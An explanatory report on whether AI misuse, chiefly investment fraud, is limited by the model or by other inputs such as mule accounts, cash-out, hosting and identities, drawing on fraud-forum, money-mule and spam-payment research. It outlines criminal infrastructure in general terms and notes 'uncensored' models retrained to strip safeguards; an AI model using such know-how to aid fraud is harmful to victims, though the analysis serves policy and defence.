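# Is AI misuse limited by the model or by the other inputs it needs?

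## The claim and what a misuse operation needs

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. Swindlers use cloned voices to pose as a victim's boss or grandchild, and abusers use image generators to make sexual pictures of people without their consent. A scam also needs bank accounts, a propaganda campaign needs an audience, and a biological weapon needs materials and a laboratory. Discussion of misuse tends to focus on the model's knowledge, the quality of its output and what it refuses to do, but some researchers argue that the other inputs often determine how much harm people do more than the model's ability does. If they are right, that affects how developers should test models for danger and where governments, banks and platforms should focus their efforts.

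### Misuse, uplift and complementary inputs

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) separates misuse from malfunctions, in which an AI system fails or behaves unexpectedly, and from systemic risks, which come from wide deployment across society. A misused model may be working perfectly. The harmful aim belongs to the user, and the model may do exactly what the user asks. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) draws the line against misalignment at this point, since in misalignment the system's own behaviour departs from what people intended. The same paper writes the capability of a user who has AI help as

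$$C_{\text{user,eff}} = f(C_{\text{user}}, C_{\text{AI}}, X)$$

Here $C_{\text{user}}$ is what the user can do unaided, $C_{\text{AI}}$ is what the model can do, and $X$ is the external access available to the two together. The formula is only a sketch. It has no numbers and doesn't specify whether the help improves anything. It is useful because it makes $X$ a separate term, whereas a test of the model alone measures only $C_{\text{AI}}$.

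Uplift is the increase in a person's ability to cause harm with an AI model, compared with the tools that person already had. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose measuring it as a ratio, $U = \text{HAI}/\text{H}$, where HAI is how well people perform a task with the model and H is how well they perform it without the model. People in the comparison group keep their search engines, manuals and ordinary software, so uplift excludes what they could have found with a web search. A ratio of 1 means the model added nothing, and a ratio of 5 means people did five times as well with it. If nobody could do the task without the model, H is zero and the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that the model has given people a new capability.

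A complementary input is something other than the model, such as a bank account or a laboratory, that an operation needs and that makes the model's help more valuable. The model's help also makes the input more valuable. For example, a swindler can make more use of a thousand persuasive messages and an account to receive the money together than of either alone.

### One scam in six stages

Investment fraud makes a good example because it is so costly. It led the 2025 loss table of IC3, the FBI's internet crime complaint centre, at $8.6 billion. (Losses that complainants linked to AI, across all types of crime, came to $893 million out of nearly $21 billion, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time*. That figure presumably misses victims who never noticed the AI.)

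Suppose five people set up a fake cryptocurrency trading site. They want strangers to see an advertisement for it, chat for a few weeks with a friendly "adviser", and then send their savings. One of these strangers is a retired bus driver with €40,000.

*All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026) divides fraud into a value chain of six stages, from preparation to profit: capability, data acquisition, technique, identity, execution and extraction. It bases the scheme on 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments from nine fraud communities on Dread, a discussion forum on the Tor anonymity network. It does not assume that every fraud passes through the stages in order. Several of the communities deal in stolen cards and forged documents, so the scheme fits investment scams a little loosely.

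Capability is the technical groundwork. The crew needs a website that displays fake profits, a domain name, and a server whose owner will not take the site down at the first complaint. A language model, the kind of AI that reads and writes text, can do much of the programming, but it cannot provide the server. Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026) describes "bullet-proof" hosting companies, which ignore abuse notices and judicial takedown requests, and criminal networks that have started to run their own hardware instead.

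Next the crew needs people to contact. In the scheme, data acquisition covers stolen card details and personal records; for the trading site, it might be a list of names and phone numbers. Such data has long been for sale. Sundriyal and colleagues mention Genesis Market, which dealt in about 1.5 million compromised digital identities before the authorities seized it in 2023. Europol adds that fraudsters sell victims' data on to other criminals, who target the same people again. A model can tidy such a list and, with web search, add public facts about the people on it, but the crew has to get the leaked records elsewhere.

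A language model can help most at the technique stage, which is knowing what story to tell, in what order, and what to answer when the bus driver has doubts. It can write fluently in the driver's language even if nobody in the crew speaks it. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026) identifies two functions that could help a fraudster. Advanced reasoning could keep a false story consistent over a long exchange and adapt it to the target's replies, and web search could make the advice more accurate and specific. Both ideas come from model documentation, research papers and consumer trend reports, so they are hypotheses to test. Mainstream models have safeguards against such requests, but "uncensored" versions have been retrained to remove them.

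The crew must also pass for a real firm and for real customers, which means getting through identity checks. An identity check, which bankers call "know your customer", is the proof of identity that a bank or platform asks for before it opens an account. AI gives some help with this, mostly through image generators. KTVU's summary of the FBI report includes AI-generated identification documents among scammers' tools. Other parts of a false identity are physical. Many services ask for a working phone number, and criminals supply one using SIM boxes, devices that each hold hundreds of SIM cards. Europol reports the arrest in October 2025 of seven Latvians whose farm of at least 1,200 SIM boxes ran 40,000 SIM cards, with numbers registered to people from over 80 countries. The farm's customers had opened more than 49 million online accounts. According to Europol, associates stock such farms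 by travelling to countries where they can buy SIM cards in bulk with little or no registration, then carrying the cards to the boxes.

Execution is the live attack. Sundriyal and colleagues mainly have attacks on banks in mind, whereas the trading site's target is a person. For the bus driver to see the advertisement, the crew needs an advertising account, money for the placement, and a platform that doesn't block it. Europol reports that crypto investment fraud now happens largely on very large online platforms, where criminal marketers deliver victims to fraudsters in huge numbers. Somebody then has to talk to the driver. A model can do much of this, and fraud centres already use voice chatbots to screen prospective victims before a human operator takes over. But a model can't give the crew an audience or make the driver's bank approve an unusual transfer.

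Suppose the bank does approve it. The €40,000 then moves along a payment rail, a system that carries money, such as a card network, bank transfers or cryptocurrency. It has to arrive in an account in somebody's name, and if that name belongs to one of the five, the police will soon have a suspect. This is the problem of extraction, and the usual solution is a money mule, a person whose account receives stolen money and passes it on. *What is a money mule?*, a page by the US consumer finance regulator, the CFPB, explains that some mules know they are helping criminals and others do not. Recruiters find them through job advertisements, social media posts that promise easy money, or fake romances. According to the US Department of Justice's *Money Mule Initiative*, the mule may then wire the money onwards, buy gift cards or virtual currency with it, or hand over access to the account.

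The crew still has to launder the money, or hide where it came from, and cash out, or turn it into money that the five can keep and spend. One route goes through cryptocurrency. A "mixer" pools the coins of many users so that investigators lose the trail, and an exchange or a cash desk turns the coins back into ordinary money. Speed helps the crew, because a bank can freeze only what is still in the account. Finance Magnates' *Singapore Sees Cyber Scams Soar 61%* reports a warning from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, that fraudsters can often convert their takings before anyone detects and freezes them. A language model could write the message that recruits a mule, but it can't supply an account in a real person's name.

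### Renting the missing parts

The five don't have to do all this themselves. Cybercrime-as-a-service is a trade in which specialists sell each part of an operation to other criminals. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) describe how it developed. Sellers first offered hacking tools that buyers found hard to use, and a second market then formed to help buyers configure and run them. Sellers eventually found that they earned more by keeping the tool and charging for its use together with the labour of supporting it. The Latvian SIM farm worked on this model, and laundering does too. FATF describes a Cambodia-based financial conglomerate that used the same infrastructure to launder at least $4 billion between 2021 and 2025 for both organised fraud schemes and North Korean cyber thieves.

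This trade complicates the claim about other inputs. A crew without its own mule accounts can rent some, so lacking them does not limit it much. A shortage across the whole market would still affect the crew, through high fees, long waits or suppliers who run off with the money. Sharing suppliers also makes crews vulnerable, because when the police shut down one laundering service, they disrupt every scam that was using it.

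### The argument

The binding input is the one whose supply limits output now, so that more of any other input changes little. With that term, the claim comes out as four premises:

1. Misuse needs several inputs, and the AI model is only one of them.
2. The inputs are complements. Each is worth more when the others are available, and none can easily take another's place.
3. At present, in many cases, the binding input is something other than the model.
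4. AI cannot readily supply that input, and its supply does not grow quickly when demand for it rises.

People who accept these premises conclude that tests of the model alone give a poor estimate of the harm it will cause, and that acting on the other inputs often prevents more harm than acting on the model.

As an invented example, suppose the crew's mule accounts can carry €100,000 a week before banks close them, and the crew already persuades enough people to fill them. A better model then doubles the number of people who are ready to pay. The uplift ratio is 2 for persuasion but 1 for the money the crew gets away with, because the accounts can't carry the extra payments. A crew with plenty of spare accounts and too few victims would double its takings with the same model. Persuasion scores can also understate harm. A model with middling scores for persuasive writing might be good at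 producing documents that pass an identity check, and if the crew lacks accounts, that model does more harm than its scores suggest. This is why the first conclusion uses "misjudge" rather than "overstate".

The conclusion that model-only tests mislead requires only that misuse takes several complementary inputs and that the scarce one is often not the model. The advice to act elsewhere needs more support, because the effect of restricting accounts would soon fade if AI could open them itself, or if recruiters could find twice as many mules within a month of a small rise in fees. The advice also depends on a condition missing from the four premises, that the authorities can reduce the supply at a tolerable cost without offenders simply moving to another supplier or method (criminologists call this displacement).

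The claim depends mostly on the premise that the model is not the limiting input, which is a factual question whose answer may vary by kind of misuse and by year. In fraud, the limiting input could be accounts or ways to cash out. For influence campaigns, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites theoretical work and simulations suggesting that the cost of distribution and the difficulty of changing minds will limit the effect of AI-written persuasion. For biological weapons, the limiting input could be materials, equipment or practical laboratory skill.

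Hughes and colleagues lean towards the claim, since they conclude from underground forums that coding did not limit the scale of cybercrime. Europol leans against it. It reports that AI tools already lower the barrier to entry, and it expects agentic AI (systems that plan and carry out tasks by themselves) to raise the threat from online fraud to unprecedented levels.

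## Three meanings of bottleneck and how inputs combine

People who think something other than the model limits misuse tend to call that thing a bottleneck. Researchers use the word in at least three ways, and it is easy to mistake evidence of one kind of bottleneck for evidence of another. Even if the inputs are all complements, a better model can have no effect, a moderate effect or a large one, depending on how the inputs combine.

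### Hard stages, binding inputs and chokepoints

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind, an AI developer, define a bottleneck as a stage of a cyberattack "presenting significant hurdles for the attacker". To find these stages, they asked ten of Google's offensive security experts what it would cost a Google expert of median skill, working without AI, to repeat thirteen damaging past attacks, such as the WannaCry ransomware of 2017. The experts estimated days of work and direct expenses for each phase, and the researchers priced the work at a salary of $500,000. Any phase that made up at least 10% of an attack's total cost counted as a bottleneck.

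Weaponisation, in which attackers prepare the malicious program, passed that mark in nine of the thirteen attacks and took 36% of the resources on average. Reconnaissance, the study of the target, passed it in seven and took 19% on average. Installing the program on the victim's machines took only 3% on average. With only thirteen attacks, a single one can change an average substantially. The final phase, in which attackers do what they broke in to do, cost $525,000 on average, but $16,500 if the SolarWinds espionage campaign of 2020 is excluded.

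Some criminologists use "bottleneck" in a similar way. *Organized Financial Cybercrime* (2020) treats bottlenecks as logistical problems that offenders must solve for a crime to succeed. It identifies spending the proceeds safely as a major bottleneck.

Economists use "bottleneck" in another sense, to mean a constraint that does the most to hold back growth. *Growth Diagnostics* (Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco, 2008) argued that governments of poor countries should look for the few constraints of this kind instead of working through long lists of reforms. This report's use of "binding" comes from that work. Whether an input binds depends on how scarce it is relative to the others. *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth* (Santos and Hani, 2021) notes that a country's skills limit its growth only when they are scarcer than the inputs they are combined with. A country with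 poor schools might gain little from better ones if its factories have no electricity.

A third meaning comes from research on email spam. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) looked for the stage at which spammers had the fewest alternatives, ideally one where switching suppliers was also costly. Such a stage can be called a "chokepoint". Having few suppliers is not enough to make a stage a chokepoint. A small number of servers hosted most of the spammers' shops, but new servers were cheap and quick to get, whereas replacing a bank took time and money.

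Each kind of bottleneck can occur without the other two. For example, a ransomware gang might spend a third of its budget on writing the program that locks companies' files, so that stage is hard. But plenty of programmers could have written it, and the gang writes it once and uses it on a hundred companies. The number of companies the gang can extort depends on how many negotiators it has. An AI model that wrote the program in a day would save the gang money but get it hardly any more victims.

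Suppose a crew recruits its money mules through fake job advertisements. Writing the advertisements takes an hour and no skill. The crew doesn't depend on any single supplier, since every mule is a separate person. But only three people a week fall for the advertisements, and the crew has more victims ready to send money than accounts to receive it. Mules are therefore the binding input, even though finding them is neither a hard stage nor a chokepoint.

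A seller of counterfeit watches might take every card payment through one bank. The bank handles all the orders without trouble, and only the number of customers limits sales, so payment is neither hard nor binding. It is still a chokepoint, because the seller might have no income for weeks if the bank closed the account.

Rodriguez and colleagues looked for hard stages because they wanted to know where AI could make attacks cheaper. Levchenko and colleagues wanted to know where an intervention would hurt spammers most, so they looked for chokepoints. The claim about misuse instead needs evidence of what offenders would do with a little more of each input.

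### Starting, growing and running out of room

The answer can change as a crime spreads. Anderson, Clayton and colleagues (2021), in *Silicon den*, treat cybercriminals as entrepreneurs and ask what lets a new kind of crime start, grow and level off. Their model of this trajectory has six elements:

1. preconditions that make the crime possible
2. barriers to entry, such as a skill or a resource that a beginner lacks
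3. pathways to scale, which are the ways of growing beyond the first experiments
4. bottlenecks that inhibit scaling
5. defenders who are absent or ineffective
6. saturation, where competition for resources or some other limit stops further growth

For the fake trading site, a precondition might be that many people already buy cryptocurrency online. The barrier to entry is building a convincing site. A crew could grow by hiring more people to chat with victims, until it runs short of mule accounts. Saturation comes when several crews pursue the same savers, or when most people have heard of the trick.

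Lowering a barrier to entry lets more people start, but it may not increase total harm by much. If forty crews compete for the mule accounts that ten crews used before, most of them will steal very little. Sources also disagree on whether AI has lowered the barrier at all. Europol reports that it has, but Hughes and colleagues found that generative AI had not significantly reduced the skill barrier in the cybercrime underground, where beginners got little out of coding assistants compared with ready-made scripts. Even if Europol is right, its forecast of an unprecedented threat from online fraud also requires crews to get past whatever limits their growth. Hughes and colleagues identify the "boring" work of administration, cashing out and managing customers as a key barrier to growth for many criminal businesses.

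Anderson and colleagues write on their blog, Light Blue Touchpaper, that cybercriminals run a technology start-up "with the financial infrastructure of an ice-cream stall". Unlike ordinary start-ups, criminals cannot raise venture capital, so they have to pay for any expansion out of profits. Growth may therefore take a while, even when a better model makes a crime more profitable.

### Three ways to combine the same inputs

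The fact that inputs are complements doesn't determine how much output rises when only one of them improves, and the three models below give different answers. Their numbers illustrate the logic and are not estimates of real crime. They are invented unless a source is named.

**Fixed proportions.** Suppose every theft needs one unit each of text, stolen data, an account for contacting the victim, a false identity and cash-out. A crew has enough text for 200 thefts a week, data for 500, contact accounts for 80, identities for 60 and cash-out for 20. Its output is the smallest of these numbers:

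$$Q = \min(200,\ 500,\ 80,\ 60,\ 20) = 20$$

If a better model triples the text to 600, the crew still commits 20 thefts. With 50% more cash-out, it commits 30. More cash-out could keep raising the number of thefts up to 60, where identities would become the binding input.

The same arithmetic applies to restrictions on the AI system. If a developer's safeguards cut the crew's text from enough for 200 thefts a week to enough for 50, the crew still commits 20. The safeguards prevent thefts only if they cut the text below what 20 thefts require. So if a better AI system would add little harm because other inputs are the limit, making the system worse may also prevent little harm.

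**A chain of probabilities.** The second model follows a single attempt. Say that a target keeps talking with probability 0.5, that a target who keeps talking agrees to pay with probability 0.4, and that the bank then lets the payment through with probability 0.1. The chance that the whole attempt succeeds is

$$0.5 \times 0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.02$$

If better messages raise the first probability to 0.75, the product becomes 0.03 and the crew succeeds 50% more often, even though the bank, the crew's weakest link, still stops nine payments in ten. Raising the probability at the bank stage from 0.1 to 0.15 would have the same effect.

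So in this model no single input sets the limit, and the same proportional improvement has the same effect at any stage. But the weak stage has more room for improvement. Perfect messages could at most double the crew's success, from 0.02 to 0.04, whereas a bank that let everything through would multiply it by ten. The calculation also assumes that changing one stage doesn't affect the others, which may well be false. Better messages could keep more hesitant people talking, and they might be less likely to pay. Or a model could coach victims on what to tell the bank, which would improve two stages at once.

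**Cost shares.** The third model concerns money. If AI divides the cost of some tasks by $k$, and those tasks made up a share $s$ of the total, the new cost as a fraction of the old one is

$$1 - s + \frac{s}{k}$$

With $s = 0.4$ and $k = 4$, the cost of an attack falls to $0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7$ of its original level, a saving of 30%. Even if AI did those tasks for free, the other 60% of the cost would remain. If a crew had a fixed budget and could buy everything it needed at unchanged prices, it could carry out $1/0.7$, or about 1.43, times as many attacks.

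An attack with the average cost shares from the survey by Rodriguez and colleagues would cost 27% less if AI cut the cost of weaponisation by three quarters. It would cost 3% less if AI made installation free. These figures probably overstate the savings for criminals a little, because the survey priced labour at a Google salary. A gang that pays its programmers less spends a smaller share of its budget on the kind of work AI replaces, and a larger share on servers and other purchases.

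The three models can all apply to the same operation. Suppose the crew talks to 1,000 people a week and 2% of them pay, which gives 20 payments. Better messages raise the success rate to 3%, which gives 30. If the crew's mule accounts can handle only 20 payments a week, the crew can't collect the other ten and takes in no more money than before.

### What happens when crews bid for the scarce input

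The fixed-proportions model is the most favourable to the claim that other inputs limit harm, but it assumes that the supply of cash-out is fixed at 20 units. People supply cash-out for a fee. If AI makes everything else cheaper, crews can afford a higher fee, which may lead more people to supply cash-out.

To see how much difference this makes, suppose that each theft yields €100, that it needs one unit of cash-out, and that everything else costs €40. Assume also that anyone can set up a crew. As long as crews make a profit, new ones will enter and bid for cash-out, and the price will rise until the profit is gone. If $R$ is the yield of a theft and $c$ the cost of everything except cash-out, the price $p$ settles at

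$$p = R - c = 100 - 40 = 60$$

Now AI cuts the other costs from €40 to €10. Crews would make €30 on each theft at the old price, so they bid against one another again until cash-out costs €90. The price has gone up by half. How much more cash-out people then offer depends on the supply elasticity, the percentage by which the quantity supplied grows when the price rises by one percent. If that elasticity is a constant $\varepsilon$, then

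$$\frac{Q_{\text{new}}}{Q_{\text{old}}} = \left(\frac{90}{60}\right)^{\varepsilon} = 1.5^{\varepsilon}$$

Each theft still needs exactly one unit of cash-out, so thefts grow at the same rate. Starting from 20 thefts a week, the results are:

| Supply elasticity of cash-out | Thefts a week with AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | none |
| 0.5 | about 24 | 22% |
| 1 | 30 | 50% |
| 2 | 45 | 125% |

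Complementarity alone does not mean that uplift is small. In every row, the inputs are strict complements, so none can replace another. Cash-out is always the binding input, and AI supplies none of it. Yet the increase in thefts ranges from zero to 125%, depending only on how readily people supply more cash-out. Anyone who expects small uplift therefore also has to argue that this supply grows slowly.

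If the elasticity is zero, AI causes no extra thefts, but it still changes who gets the money. The crews' saving of €30 per theft goes entirely to the people who run the accounts and launder the proceeds. That windfall is likely to attract newcomers eventually, so an elasticity close to zero over a week may be much higher over a year.

The effect is also smaller if launderers already take most of the yield for cash-out. Suppose cash-out costs €90 and everything else costs €10. If AI makes everything else four times cheaper, criminals save €7.50, so they can bid the price of cash-out up to at most €97.50, an increase of about 8%. Even at an elasticity of 2, thefts then grow by 17%, compared with 125% in the earlier example.

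Free entry may be too strong an assumption. A few established gangs might keep part of the saving as profit, so the price would rise less and fewer people would take up laundering. The lack of outside finance that Anderson and colleagues describe would also slow the adjustment. The other inputs are limited too. At an elasticity of 3, the formula gives 67 thefts a week, but the crew in the example has identities for only 60.

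### How to recognise a binding input

Outsiders rarely see a gang's accounts, so they have to use indirect signs to work out which input is scarce. Development economists have a similar problem with countries. Santos and Hani use four signs adapted from Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner's *Doing Growth Diagnostics in Practice* (2008): the price of an input, people's attempts to get around a shortage of it, which activities thrive without it, and what happens when there is more of it. Idle stocks of the other inputs are a further clue, though all five signs can mislead.

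The price that matters is the shadow price, which is what one more unit of an input would be worth to the person using it. For the crew that had text for 200 thefts and cash-out for 20, one more unit of text is worth nothing, while one more unit of cash-out allows another theft. The price people pay can be quite different. Santos and Hani give the example of subsidised electricity, which may have a low official price in a country with constant power cuts. Money mules are perhaps a clearer case. Someone who thinks they are helping a sweetheart may pass on stolen money for nothing, so a crew can be desperate for mules and still pay very little for them. A high price doesn't necessarily mean that an input is scarce, either. It may only compensate launderers for the risk of prison, and crews may be able to buy as much laundering as they want at that price. A rise in price also doesn't show how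 much harm will follow, since the price of cash-out goes from €60 to €90 in every row of the table above.

An input can be rare without being the bottleneck, because there may be little demand for it. Santos and Hani describe Chiapas, the poorest state in Mexico, where the average worker in 2010 had 2.2 fewer years of schooling than the average Mexican worker. Workers in Chiapas also earned about 36% less than workers elsewhere in Mexico with the same schooling, experience, gender and ethnic origin. If employers had been competing for scarce skills, they would presumably have paid more. Similarly, a fraud forum may have few offers of forged documents because few people want to buy them.

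Idle stocks seem to be more direct evidence, but only if the idle goods are usable. If stolen records lie unsold while crews wait for mule accounts, data is probably not what limits the crews. But Santos and Hani warn that unemployment among graduates can mean either that firms don't need graduates or that the local colleges taught them badly. Similarly, a large stock of stolen card numbers may be idle because the banks have already cancelled the cards, and crews may still be short of fresh ones. Crews can generate AI-written text when they need it, so the lack of a stock of unused messages doesn't show that text is scarce.

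When people go to a lot of trouble to avoid needing an input, that input may well be scarce. A firm that can't hire trained staff may train its own, and a crew that can't get bank accounts may ask its victims for cryptocurrency. But the crew might have switched because cryptocurrency is harder for the police to trace, even if bank accounts were plentiful. And if an input has no substitute, we won't see anyone looking for one, however scarce the input is.

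The question of who thrives comes from an essay by Hausmann, quoted in the World Bank's *Dani Rodrik on camels and economic growth*. The Sahara has few animals, and among them are many camels but hardly any hippopotamuses, so water probably limits animal life there. By the same reasoning, if cash-out is scarce, misuse that needs little of it should grow fastest, such as making sexual images of a classmate, which needs none. But such abuse might be growing for another reason, such as image generators becoming free and easy to use, and then its growth wouldn't show whether swindlers lack cash-out.

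The most convincing evidence comes from a change in the supply of one input. If mule accounts become easier to get and thefts rise soon afterwards, while more stolen data makes no difference, then the supply of accounts was probably limiting thefts. AI may provide such an experiment because it does not reach every stage at once. Sundriyal and colleagues found that on the fraud forums they studied, AI reached the later stages of the value chain with delays of 18 and 27 months. A sharp rise in successful fraud during those delays would suggest that the earlier stages had been holding it back. But the delays are based on forum posts, which record when people discussed AI, and they may have used it earlier or not at all. Fraud losses also change for unrelated reasons, such as the price of cryptocurrency.

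Researchers more often get to observe a loss of supply, such as when the police close a service or a bank shuts accounts, but this is weaker evidence than it seems about which input was binding. The crew in the earlier example had enough identities for 60 thefts but could cash out only 20. If the police seize most of its false identities and leave it with enough for 10, its thefts fall by half. Identities were still not the binding input before the raid, because the crew had three times as many as it could use. Losing enough of any essential input will stop an operation. A successful raid shows that the crew needed what the police took and could not quickly replace it, which is good evidence of a chokepoint. To learn whether the same input had been limiting the crew before the raid, researchers would need to know what the crew did when it had more of it.

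## Money mules and card payments: the evidence before generative AI

The claim that something other than skill or software limits online crime predates generative AI. Two groups of researchers did the most to develop it, around 2010, by studying how the money moved. Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research asked why criminals with so many stolen bank passwords weren't stealing more money. The second group, mostly at Californian universities, bought herbal pills, watches and software from spammers to find out which banks took the payments.

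### Why a stolen password is not enough

In *Phishing and Money Mules*, Florêncio and Herley start from Regulation E, a US rule that protects consumers when thieves move money out of their accounts electronically. A consumer who reports the loss within two days of discovering it loses at most $50. The bank has to cover the rest, even if she wrote her PIN on her bank card.

Under the rule, a dishonest customer could try to send her savings to a second account of her own, blame a thief and have the bank repay her. Since banks stay in business despite the rule, Florêncio and Herley infer that this fraud must be hard, and that banks must be able to trace and reverse any transfer that needs only a password. For a transfer it can't reverse, such as a wire to a foreign account, a bank usually wants the customer to come in person or confirm by phone. Thieves who have only a password can therefore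 move the money, but the bank can take it back.

Thieves use money mules to turn a reversible transfer into an irreversible one. They send money from the victim's account to the mule's, and US rules make the mule's bank release most such deposits within a few days. The victim may not notice the loss for weeks. In the meantime, the mule goes to the bank, keeps a commission and wires the rest abroad.

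Florêncio and Herley work through a theft of $100 in which the mule keeps 10%:

| | Before anyone discovers the fraud | After the bank reverses the transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Victim | −$100 | $0 |
| Bank | $0 | $0 |
| Mule | +$10 | −$90 |
| Thief | +$90 | +$90 |

The bank refunds the victim and takes $100 back from the mule, who has only $10 of it left. So the thief has in effect stolen $90 from the mule. Many mules are poor, and if the mule can't pay, the bank may never collect the debt.

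Thieves can also use a mule's account only briefly, until a victim complains, so they want to move as much money through it as they can. But a large sum may tempt the mule to keep it, and a rapid flow of money in and out may alert the bank. Florêncio and Herley suspect that managing mules is harder than stealing passwords.

### Were mules really scarce?

The best evidence for a shortage of mules comes from comparing their number with the number of stolen passwords. Florêncio and Herley, in *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?*, cite a study of Torpig, a network of hijacked computers that collected 8,310 bank passwords in ten days, a rate of about 303,000 a year. The journalist Brian Krebs interviewed more than 150 mules and reported that most of them handled a single transfer. At one transfer per mule, emptying the accounts Torpig exposed would take about 300,000 mules a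 year. The technology company Cisco estimated in 2010 that there could be as many as 10,000 stolen credentials for every available mule.

If so, a small fall in password theft would not reduce fraud. Even halving it would leave 5,000 passwords for each mule. Florêncio and Herley compare the passwords to a lake that drains through a narrow pipe, so a smaller inflow doesn't change the outflow. This reasoning fits the fixed-proportions model, and it led them to advise banks to spend on catching suspicious transfers rather than on stronger logins. The raw ratio exaggerates the surplus, because many stolen passwords are presumably useless: the account is empty or the owner has changed the password. But if Cisco's figure was roughly right, there would still be about 100 usable passwords for each mule even if 99% were worthless.

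Their other argument is about prices. Sellers on underground markets were offering stolen credentials for about 5% or less of the money in the account. Someone who could easily empty an account holding $5,000 would hardly sell access to it for $250. Florêncio and Herley conclude that emptying the account is the difficult part, and that passwords are cheap because there are too few mules to use them.

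*Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver* (2009), an earlier paper by the same two researchers, explains the low prices differently. The chat channels where people traded stolen data were full of cheats, known as "rippers". This made them what economists call a lemon market, where buyers can't tell good data from bad and so will pay little for any of it. Criminals with something valuable therefore prefer to work with partners they trust. On this account, a password might be worth a great deal to an organised gang and still sell for almost nothing in a public channel.

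Both explanations may be true. In the later work, Florêncio and Herley argue that cheats lower the market price, while the shortage of mules lowers the value of a genuine password. We can't tell from the public price how much each contributes. The 5% figure comes from anonymous sellers' asking prices, not from recorded sales, and Florêncio and Herley knew of no published study that had observed a completed sale on these markets.

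Phishers, who send messages that trick people into giving up their passwords, may also choose targets in a way that reflects a shortage of cash-out. In 2007, less than 1% of phishing attacks targeted the four largest US investment firms, while 40% targeted PayPal. One of the four, Fidelity, managed $1.3 trillion, about a hundred times what PayPal handled in payments that year, and PayPal offered its customers a stronger login than Fidelity did. Florêncio and Herley argue that phishers preferred PayPal because it exists to send money to strangers, whereas savings are hard to get out of Fidelity. But a phisher who emails people at random would also do better targeting a company that more of them use.

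This evidence doesn't show what would have happened with more mules. In their second paper, Florêncio and Herley say that banks' fraud detection could also have been the bottleneck. If banks were already stopping most transfers, doubling the number of mules might not have doubled the amount stolen. They also limit their conclusions to US consumer accounts. Regulation E did not cover small businesses, which thieves often targeted.

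### The banks behind the spam

Levchenko and colleagues had more direct evidence because they bought goods advertised in spam. They collected nearly a billion spam links between August and October 2010 and traced many of them to 45 "affiliate programmes" selling medicines, replica luxury goods and pirated software. These programmes run the shops, take the payments, ship the goods and pay spammers a commission, typically 30–50%, on the sales they bring in.

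The researchers tried to make 120 purchases. The card system authorised 76 of them, 56 went through to final payment, and 49 of those orders arrived. Card records for the 76 authorised purchases showed which bank acted for the seller. There were only 13 banks, and three served the programmes behind more than 95% of the spam for these goods. That percentage counts spam messages rather than sales, so it would overstate the importance of a programme that advertised heavily but sold little. It also assumes that all of a programme's shops used the same bank, which the test purchases largely confirmed.

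The banks were also harder to replace than the spammers' other suppliers:

| Supplier | How concentrated | How easy to replace |
|---|---|---|
| Registrars, which sell domain names | One registrar sold almost 40% of the spammers' domains | About 900 accredited registrars; many names under $1 in bulk |
| Hosting companies | One company hosted over 10% of the shops' web servers | Thousands of companies; some hosting from $30 a month |
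| Sellers' banks | Three banks served over 95% of the spam | Few willing banks; at least five days for a new account, often longer |

The researchers kept placing orders for four months after the main study. Many programmes stayed with the same bank, and most of those that switched moved to another bank already on the list. Only one new bank appeared, which suggests that sellers had few other banks to use.

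The banks were therefore a chokepoint, but nothing in the study suggests that they limited how many pills were sold. A more persuasive advertisement might well have sold more through the same three banks. Florêncio and Herley's argument implies that better phishing messages would have added little to theft, but the spam study doesn't support the same conclusion about better advertisements.

### What happened when the accounts closed

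*Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) followed 40 programmes for over two years and made 676 attempts to order, of which 429 succeeded. In November 2011, owners of software and medicine brands began complaining to card networks about sellers' merchant accounts, the bank accounts through which sellers take card payments. An owner would buy a counterfeit, identify the account from the card record and report it to the network, which could fine the seller's bank. In all but a handful of cases, the account was out of use within 30 days.

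Accounts also fell out of use without any complaint, so McCoy and colleagues could compare what happened next in the two groups:

| Outcome of later orders | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Payment through the same bank | 67 (36%) | 5 (10%) |
| Payment through a different bank | 84 (45%) | 33 (69%) |
| No further successful order | 34 (18%) | 10 (21%) |

Complaints mostly drove sellers to another bank. Judging by whether later orders succeeded, they did much less to stop sales. Among software sellers, 6 of the 16 accounts with complaints had no successful order afterwards, compared with 8 of the 44 without. Among pharmacies, however, the share was slightly lower with complaints (4 of 32) than without (26 of 141). These numbers are small, and some orders may have failed only because the seller recognised the researchers.

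But changing banks was expensive. Banks that accept risky merchants commonly hold back 10% of those merchants' revenue for three to six months to cover refunds and fines. A seller who loses an account can also lose the money held back, which McCoy and colleagues put at over $1 million in many cases. Krebs on Security (2012) quotes the manager of one pharmacy programme complaining on a Russian-language forum about Visa fines of $25,000 for every domain that used certain brand names.

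The trade in pirated software nearly collapsed. One software company pursued every programme and then every new account a programme opened, so banks had little reason to accept these sellers as clients. OEMPay, one of the programmes, told its spammers that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing while it looked for another bank. A banking crisis caused part of the disruption, because at about the same time it hit a Latvian bank that several software sellers used. But the crisis can't explain why the sellers' new accounts kept closing too.

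Pharmacies had more money and faced less systematic pressure, and many adapted. Their main defence was to screen out test purchases, because a brand owner has to complete an order to identify the account. Fourteen programmes telephoned new customers to check their orders, and others asked for identity documents or rejected cards and internet addresses they distrusted. Some sold only to existing customers. Sellers also stopped offering the brands whose owners complained, or disguised what they were selling. By the last two months of the study, close to 70% of pharmacy payments carried a false code for the type of goods, up from just over 10% in 2010.

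These defences reduced their sales. After one programme began asking new customers for photo identification, a spammer who worked for it reported that only about 10% of orders were going through. Stefan Savage, one of the researchers, wrote in a comment under the Krebs article that card-processing fees on new accounts for online pharmacies had also roughly doubled.

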